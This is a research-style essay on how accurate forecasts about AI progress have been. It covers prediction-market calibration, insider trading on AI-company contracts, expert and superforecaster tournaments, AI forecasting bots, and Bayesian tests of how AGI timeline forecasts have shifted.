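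The two studies seem to disagree about closing prices, which Le finds nearly perfect and Bürgi and colleagues find biased. One likely reason is that Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, while two thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' study were either at most 10 cents or at least 90. The studies also disagree about politics, which is the most biased category in Le's data but no more biased than average in Bürgi and colleagues' data.

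*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) also found that calibration changed with time to expiry, in 23 million sports trades on Kalshi. In a working paper described in Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street's, Study Says* (2026), Kalshi roughly matched professional forecasts of American interest-rate decisions. But the Federal Reserve decides on rates about eight times a year, so traders get regular feedback that they would not get from an AGI contract.

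Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a score of 0.025 for 7,661 resolved markets, which looks far better than any score for AI questions, but on some sets of questions a forecaster can score that well without knowing anything. For example, if an exchange lists forty candidates for a prize as separate contracts, somebody who knows nothing about them and gives each one a 2.5% chance will score 0.024.

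### The record on AI questions

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) looked at 41 questions that asked whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Half lasted 77 days or less, and none lasted a year. The community's forecasts a quarter of the way through each question, before the answer became obvious, had a Brier score of 0.203, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

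The community expected about 17.5 of the 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. On numerical questions, such as how many machines would pass a certain speed test, the forecasts were overconfident in both directions. Fourteen of 16 answers fell outside the range the community had given a 50% chance. Eight of the 16 showed faster progress than expected, and eight showed slower progress. Some of the surprises had little to do with the difficulty of AI. Scores on one task apparently stood still because nobody had tried to improve them, and bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips.

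In 2023, after a critic called its record "near chance", Metaculus published an analysis of its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no AI questions. The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. Metaculus reasonably objected to "near chance", since random guesses would average 0.33. It also calculated that even if the community's probabilities were exactly right, bad luck would make its score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

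However, a calibrated forecaster who says 29% on every question scores 0.206, so the community was seldom both confident and right. The community did better on 88 questions with numerical answers. On a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, it scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. That baseline is weak, because anyone who looks up last year's figure can usually beat it.

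In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions commissioned by Open Philanthropy, some of which probably also appear in the earlier studies. Forecasts on these questions had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, where higher is better and treating every value as equally likely scores 0. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus replied that the comparison favoured the other questions because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusually early for the site.

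Prieto's most useful result is that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, although the forecasts taken together were neither too high nor too low. Prieto considers the idea that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, then gives reasons to doubt it. For instance, the computing questions were mostly about supercomputers that run physical simulations and have little to do with AI. If the pattern is real, shifting all timelines by the same number of years won't correct them, because forecasts of capability may need to move earlier and forecasts of economic transformation later.

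Manifold has a larger record but a less reliable analysis. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* used a skill score that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for always stating the share of markets on that topic that resolve to yes:

| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
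| All AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Across all topics, markets that went on to last about a year were barely more accurate in their first few days than the base rate. A reader then pointed out that the analysis selected markets by how long they lasted and how many traders they eventually attracted, which nobody could have known at the start. The author agreed and said the post would come down. Because the error affects every topic, a better analysis may still find the gap between AI and politics, but the exact scores are unreliable.

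### Questions that share a cause

Dillon calculated that if the community's probabilities were right and the 41 questions were independent, there was only a 2.5% chance that 11 or fewer of the developments would happen. But he doubted that the questions were independent. The answers to a dozen questions may depend on one new training method or one shortage of chips, so a single mistake by the forecasters could make all twelve forecasts less accurate.

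Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of questions. If any two of the *n* errors have a correlation of ρ,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the outcomes of Dillon's 41 questions had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, they would provide about as much information as 8 independent questions. The number of developments that happen would then typically differ from the forecast by 6.5 instead of 2.9, and a result as low as 11 would occur about one time in six. Adding more questions from the same period helps little, because even a thousand with that correlation provide less information than ten independent ones. The record of AI forecasting will therefore improve mainly as it covers more years and more kinds of progress.

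### Thin trading and manipulation

Many AI markets are small enough for one person to move the price. A play-money Manifold market on whether an AI would forecast better than 95% of the site's users had 77 traders and a volume of 6,854 mana, an average of 89 per trader. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* notes that a single Manifold user can have an outsized influence by spending enough. Real-money markets are often small too. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi sample, the median amount staked on a contract was $8,982.

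Trading volume can also be misleading. BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* explains that Polymarket doesn't require identification. One person can therefore open two accounts and sell contracts from one to the other, which is called wash trading. It makes a neglected market look busy without adding information to the price. Anyone can inspect Polymarket's trades on a public ledger, but it lists accounts without identifying their owners.

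Traders who can't move a market's price for long may try to influence how the contract is resolved. Kalshi's staff decide how its contracts resolve, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who lose money if they vote with the minority. In an earlier column, Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. A group of traders who had bet on Yes waited until Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting, then won the vote by arguing that an agreement that had already fallen through should count. The column cites this as the only case known to its writer in which the voting system itself broke down.

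Honest disputes over how a contract should resolve are more common. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the voters who settle the contract changed sides several times on whether his jacket counted as one. To settle a contract on AGI, they would have to agree on something much harder to define.

### Insider trading

Some employees of AI companies have apparently used inside information to bet on these exchanges. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new Polymarket accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 combined, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google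 Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions around OpenAI events since March 2023 as suspicious, based on signs such as account age and bet size, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. These signs alone don't prove insider trading, because some of the many people who bet on release dates will be lucky. The strongest case is OpenAI's dismissal of an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites, which Wired reported and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* summarizes. OpenAI did not disclose the trades.

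In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over bets on which people would top the company's annual list of popular searches. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* reports that prosecutors allege he looked up the unpublished list with an internal tool, risked about $2.7 million on some 25 outcomes that traders thought unlikely, and made about $1.2 million. Another trader had already noticed that the account was right 22 times out of 23. These bets were on search trends, but a colleague with access to an unreleased AI model's results could have bet on AI markets in the same way.

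Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts traders but helps people who only read the prices, because it makes the prices more accurate. Kalshi and Polymarket have used the same argument, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that they courted people with inside information as a source of "signal". The argument is plainly right for a single contract. If a model's release is two days away and the contract trades at 40 cents, an insider who buys until the price reaches 90 cents has improved the forecast.

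Insider trading can keep other people's information out of a market's prices by discouraging them from trading. Suppose a trader offers to buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and she thinks the chance is 50%. One in ten of her customers knows whether the event will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. When a customer buys, the chance that the event will happen is 55%, so she has to charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. Similarly, she can pay a seller no more than 45 cents. If four in ten customers are insiders, her prices move to 70 and 30 cents. A careful outsider who puts the chance at 65% would have bought at 55 cents but won't at 70, so the price doesn't reflect what he knows.

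Whether insiders improve a market's forecasts overall depends on how much more they know than the people they drive away. They have a large advantage on release dates. On questions about several years of AI progress, they may know only a little more than outsiders, such as the test results of models due out in a few months. Markets on those questions also need economists, engineers and historians, who might reasonably refuse to bet against a laboratory's staff. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to worry about insider trading, and ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes their race to curb it.

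### From months to a decade

A ten-year forecast covers about 47 times as long a period as the median question in Dillon's sample. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate at around two years than at less than one year, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody has a set of resolved ten-year AI questions from these platforms.

A mistaken growth rate can cause an error that is hard to notice over a few months but large over a few years. Suppose an AI capability doubles every four months, but forecasters believe it doubles every seven. After 77 days, the true level is about 20% above their forecast, a gap that a noisy benchmark could easily hide. After three years, it is more than fourteen times their forecast. These forecasters could keep a respectable record on short questions indefinitely, because each new question would start from the latest measurement, which removes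 the accumulated error.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a good short-term record should raise confidence in a crowd's long-range forecasts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a crowd is skilled at ten-year AI forecasts. She expects a crowd with that skill to do well on short-term questions 90% of the time. But a crowd without it might still do well 70% of the time, because extending recent trends and reading the rules carefully is often enough. Her confidence in the crowd's long-range skill then rises only to 56% if it does well on the short-term questions, and falls to 25% if it does badly.

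A forecaster can still rely on the crowd for the kinds of questions it has predicted well. She can use a well-traded forecast of next summer's benchmark results to judge how surprising the actual results are, which helps her update a timeline. She has to judge separately how much those results should change the chance of transformative AI by 2036, and the crowd's record on short-term questions does not test that judgement.

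## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels got right and wrong about AI

A market price combines traders' beliefs without showing who believed what or why. If a market's AI prices turn out too low, nobody can check whether the engineers among its traders were more accurate than the professional gamblers, or which mistaken argument the traders relied on. In a tournament or an expert panel, the organiser chooses the participants, asks them all the same questions and records their reasons. She can also ask each person about both next year and 2100, then check whether those who forecast next year accurately hold different views about 2100.

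The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has done much of this work on AI. Tetlock's research first identified superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute recruited two groups to forecast humanity's future. The experts knew the subject, while the superforecasters had a record of accuracy over short periods. Neither qualification guarantees that someone can predict AI decades ahead.

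### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions and gave prizes for good written explanations.

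One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass three of the four tests in the harder Metaculus question (all but the model car) and also learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. After the tournament, a survey asked about AGI directly, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. It also asked about transformative AI, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

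| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Output up more than 15% in a year by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |

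Only five to nine AI experts answered each tournament question, so one person could move their median a long way. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable but hard to reconcile. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 and a 75% chance that he would by 2100, yet they gave only a 13% chance of AGI itself by 2070. They may have thought Bostrom would apply a lower standard, or the wording may have changed their answers.

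Some answers in the survey were inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the second period includes the first. The AI experts gave 15% and 5% for the same periods. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, but 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and no team discussion, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

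Discussion brought superforecasters closer to agreement with one another, but it did not do the same for AI experts. During the tournament, the spread of median estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts.

In the teams' written explanations, people with short timelines pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more data and computing power. People with long timelines expected a shortage of training data, thought the last steps might be the hardest, and argued that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Readers can now check the argument about Metaculus against the results.

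### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to the progress that occurred. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains exam questions, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
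|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark forecasts on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted that the top scores in June 2022 would be 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, though the forecasts for two vision benchmarks were much closer. Participants in the 2022 tournament could have learned from these results before they submitted their final forecasts, but they too underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

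These results seem to justify only a modest increase in trust in the AI experts, because all four outcomes probably reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Treating the outcomes as a single event with the average probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would move a reader who began with equal trust in both groups to 72% on the experts. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 and 98% on the experts, which seems much further from the truth.

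The climate questions are another reason to be cautious about the AI experts' advantage. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median climate expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which put their forecasts closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate. Optimism about their own field could therefore explain part of the AI experts' advantage.

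On the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat a program that extended current trends or one that assumed no change. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such programs. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly enough to move an average forecaster ahead of five sixths of the others, but the median still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

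### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected one set of forecasts and then ended. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel surveyed every month. It includes computer scientists, economists, technologists, about 60 superforecasters, and a public sample of about 1,400 people weighted to represent the United States. Panelists have forecast topics including benchmark scores, hiring, robotics, data centres, cybercrime and life expectancy.

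Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the top quarter of superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

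A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The score therefore settles the question but is only a rough measure of how wrong the experts were.

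The panel's forecasts of time horizons show a similar pattern. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon as the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still be about right, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

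The same experts gave a median date of 2030 for reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters said 2028. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Together, the experts' median forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of their field at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Headlines that put AGI at 2050 omit this condition. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the median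 around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions as if one person had given both answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047.

Asking about panelists' future opinions makes such questions resolvable, but it can confuse readers. An earlier survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after criticism. The two are different because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

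Later surveys covered the consequences of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the company had already released both models.

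### Short-term accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament to test whether people who forecast well over three years have different views about the long run. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore don't support choosing a long-run view based on which forecasters were most accurate over three years.

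However, this is weak evidence that no link exists. Thirty-eight questions separate skill from luck poorly, particularly when many of them depend on the same few trends. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena* that it takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no questions to reliably detect a forecaster whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an edge half that size takes about four times as many. When accuracy scores contain so much luck, even a real correlation with long-run views will look close to zero.

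The 38 questions also covered climate technology, weapons and disease. Accuracy on the AI questions alone may be more relevant to AI timelines, but those questions are fewer and more closely related. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, which has worked well for them in politics and poorly in AI. Astral Codex Ten offers two explanations for the repeated underestimates. One is that AI capabilities are so correlated that forecasters made a single large error between 2022 and 2026, which might not recur. The other is that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better than starting from base rates in AI, although it works worse in most fields. If the second explanation is right, superforecasters' long-run AI forecasts deserve less weight than their general record suggests.

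More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms AGI. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who trusted the two groups equally would then raise their trust in the experts from 50% to 90%. If he does not, which both groups consider much more likely, that trust would fall only from 50% to 48%.

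### From benchmarks to the economy

Forecasters underestimated what AI systems would be able to do, but that doesn't show that they underestimate the effect on the economy. A 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the two separately. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the sample included 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61% of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, while the experts' median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5%, close to the historical trend. In Klement's summary, moderate progress added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to forecast growth, and even with rapid progress only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4%.

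In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median LEAP expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median expert also gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth in that case.

Given these conditional forecasts, correcting the benchmark errors alone would have a limited effect on growth forecasts. Suppose an economist expects 5% growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, for an average forecast of 2.75%. If the benchmark results persuade her to raise that chance to 75%, her forecast rises to 4.25%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, she would expect only 5%, far below the 15% used to define transformative AI in the tournament's survey. To expect 15%,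 she would also have to change her mind about how the economy responds to AI.

If forecasters misjudged AI capabilities because they relied on past trends, they may be making the same mistake about economic growth, which they also expect to stay near its trend. No past technology could do most office work, so the economic record may not include a comparable case. Industry specialists expect more growth than the other groups do, and they may also know more about what the systems can do. Klement suspects, however, that they are partly promoting their own business.

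However, developers can train a model for a benchmark, while a hospital has to change its procedures, staff and legal arrangements before it benefits from that model. The tournament's climate forecasts were too optimistic about technologies that someone had to build and pay for, while its benchmark forecasts were too pessimistic. Many LEAP panelists similarly doubt that AI will soon do much about tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, because they think poverty and weak health systems limit treatment more than a shortage of drugs does. On this view, forecasters who underestimated test scores need not have underestimated AI's effect on output, and they might even be too optimistic about adoption.

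Forecasts also depend on the measure used. LEAP asks panelists to rank AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The top two levels together give a 35% chance by 2040 of something at least as important as agriculture, which is close to the usual definition of transformative AI. Yet the same panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some experts may think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. Others probably interpret "millennium" more loosely than they would a growth rate.

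### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the human forecasters in these studies. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI models on two types of question, as Epoch AI explains. "Market" questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and "dataset" questions are generated automatically from databases such as Yahoo Finance. The outcomes are unknown when the models answer, so the models can't have seen them in training. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the institute thought the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

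Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new models with human scores from a single exercise in 2024, using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer 2026. The published significance test implies an uncertainty of about six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs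 finished first, second and fifth in the open Metaculus Cup in September 2026.

Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he has since begun working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

Matching people is easier than beating a market. ForecastBench gives models the current price on market questions, so a model can do as well as the market by copying that price. Dominus (2026, *The Copier Line*) examined all 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. None beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since luck alone would make some of several hundred forecasters look skilled.

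*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten older models on 150 Kalshi markets without showing them the prices. Just after a market opened, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's (lower is better). Shortly before closing, its score was 83% higher than the market's. AI forecasts may therefore be most useful for new or neglected questions, where few people have traded. Long-dated AI contracts often fit that description, but every model did worse than the market on questions about science and technology.

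### Whether AI forecasts add independent information

Adding AI forecasters to a human crowd helps most when the AI and the crowd make different mistakes. If a crowd and an AI system are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by 35% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, but by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9.

Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's, which suggests that the models add some information the market lacks. But they also found that no average of two models beat the market overall, because information that differs from the crowd's is of little use if it is much less accurate. Using more bots does not guarantee a better forecast either. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best nearly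 tied with them.

People consult language models when forecasting, which could make their forecasts more alike. In an experiment described in *AI-augmented predictions*, language-model assistants improved people's accuracy and did not consistently reduce the variety of their forecasts.

For AI timelines, the errors are probably much more correlated. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. It counts as one of their failures that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. Language models are trained on human writing, including published timelines and the reasoning behind them. If a model and a human panel both forecast 2050, their agreement may reflect the same sources and the same reliance on base rates.

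The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading AI models continually estimate catastrophic risks. Combining their estimates reduces errors peculiar to one model but doesn't remove errors they share. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to adopt a fast-timelines view doesn't solve the problem either, because the model raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

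## Whether long-range AGI forecasts have moved as Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule limits how much a rational forecaster should expect her probabilities to move, whatever the outcome. Anyone can therefore check how a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 has changed, even though nobody can score it yet. The two Metaculus questions about AGI suit this test because they have been open since 2020 and their forecast dates have moved by decades.

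### The Metaculus dates since 2020

Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They don't name the question, but it is probably the harder one ("first general AI system"). In mid-2023 The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the median for the easier question ("weakly general AI") was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020, so the early 2020 median must have been around 2051.

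Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the next reading. Most later readings come from archived copies of two question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Longterm Wiki gives the median for the second, harder question as of the start of 2025.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" | Nearby event |
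|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 | GPT-3, mid-2020 |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | ChatGPT, a month later |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Around the end of 2024 | December 2026 | July 2031 | OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 |
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | |
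| April 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | |

The table omits some reversals. For example, the median for the harder question was as early as April 2030 when Metaculus had 1,499 forecasts for it, some time before August 2025.

Most of the fall in the forecasts came before ChatGPT's release. By October 2022, the forecast for the easier question had fallen by about 23 years and the forecast for the harder one by about 30. ChatGPT and later models therefore can't explain most of the change, although GPT-3 and the language and image models of early 2022 might.

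Since the end of 2024, both median dates have again moved later, by roughly one month per month. In December 2024 the easier question's median was about 24 months away. It was 21 months away in July 2025, 24 in October 2025 and April 2026, and 25 in July 2026. The harder question's median stayed between six and eight years away.

If a forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate, her median date slips in just this way. With a median wait of two years, she gives a 25% chance of arrival within ten months and a 75% chance within four years. The Metaculus forecast in December 2024 was close to this, with a 25% chance within about nine months and a 75% chance within just under five years. The slide is therefore what Bayes' rule would produce if nothing relevant had happened in those nineteen months, though a great deal happened in AI.

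Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" pattern in older predictions, which tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made, though the dataset is small. The Metaculus forecasts don't fit this pattern, since the predicted wait on the harder question shrank from about fifty years to about six.

### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of someone's probabilities, with no judgment about how she should have interpreted the news. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, her expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and for any kind of evidence.

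For example, a forecaster watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will be heads. Her forecast starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a total movement of 5/16 either way. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty.

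The rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. If a probability moves from *p* to *q*, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*)

Since the average *q* must equal *p*, the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive whenever the probability moves in the direction of 50%. Persistent excess movement therefore means the forecaster keeps drifting back towards 50%, as people do when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before it. Too little movement suggests the forecaster underreacts to news or clings to first impressions.

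Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 40%, then to 15%, then to 35%. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1925. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), rises by 0.1375, from 0.09 to 0.2275. The excess is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. Since her uncertainty rose, the excess is 0.1925 + 0.1375 = 0.33.

A perfect Bayesian could easily move this much. If she starts at 10%, she should expect a total movement of 0.09 by the time the question resolves. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that it reaches 0.1925 is at most 0.09/0.1925, or 47%. By the same argument, we could reject the hypothesis that she is Bayesian at the usual 5% level only if her movement passed 1.8, which would take about twenty more round trips between 35% and 15%. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, this argument gives a cutoff of 5. Augenblick and Rabin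 prove that 2.69 is enough, but almost nobody's forecast of a single event moves even that much.

A single series is also not enough to show that a forecaster moves too little. If she stays at 10% until the deadline and the event doesn't happen, her movement is only 0.01, but nine out of ten such forecasts should end this way.

Luck averages out over many series. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their standard test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Questions that start at 20% have an expected movement of 0.16 each, so about nineteen of them would reach that total. But the questions would have to be fairly unrelated, and one strong AI model can move the forecasts on every AI question on a platform in the same week.

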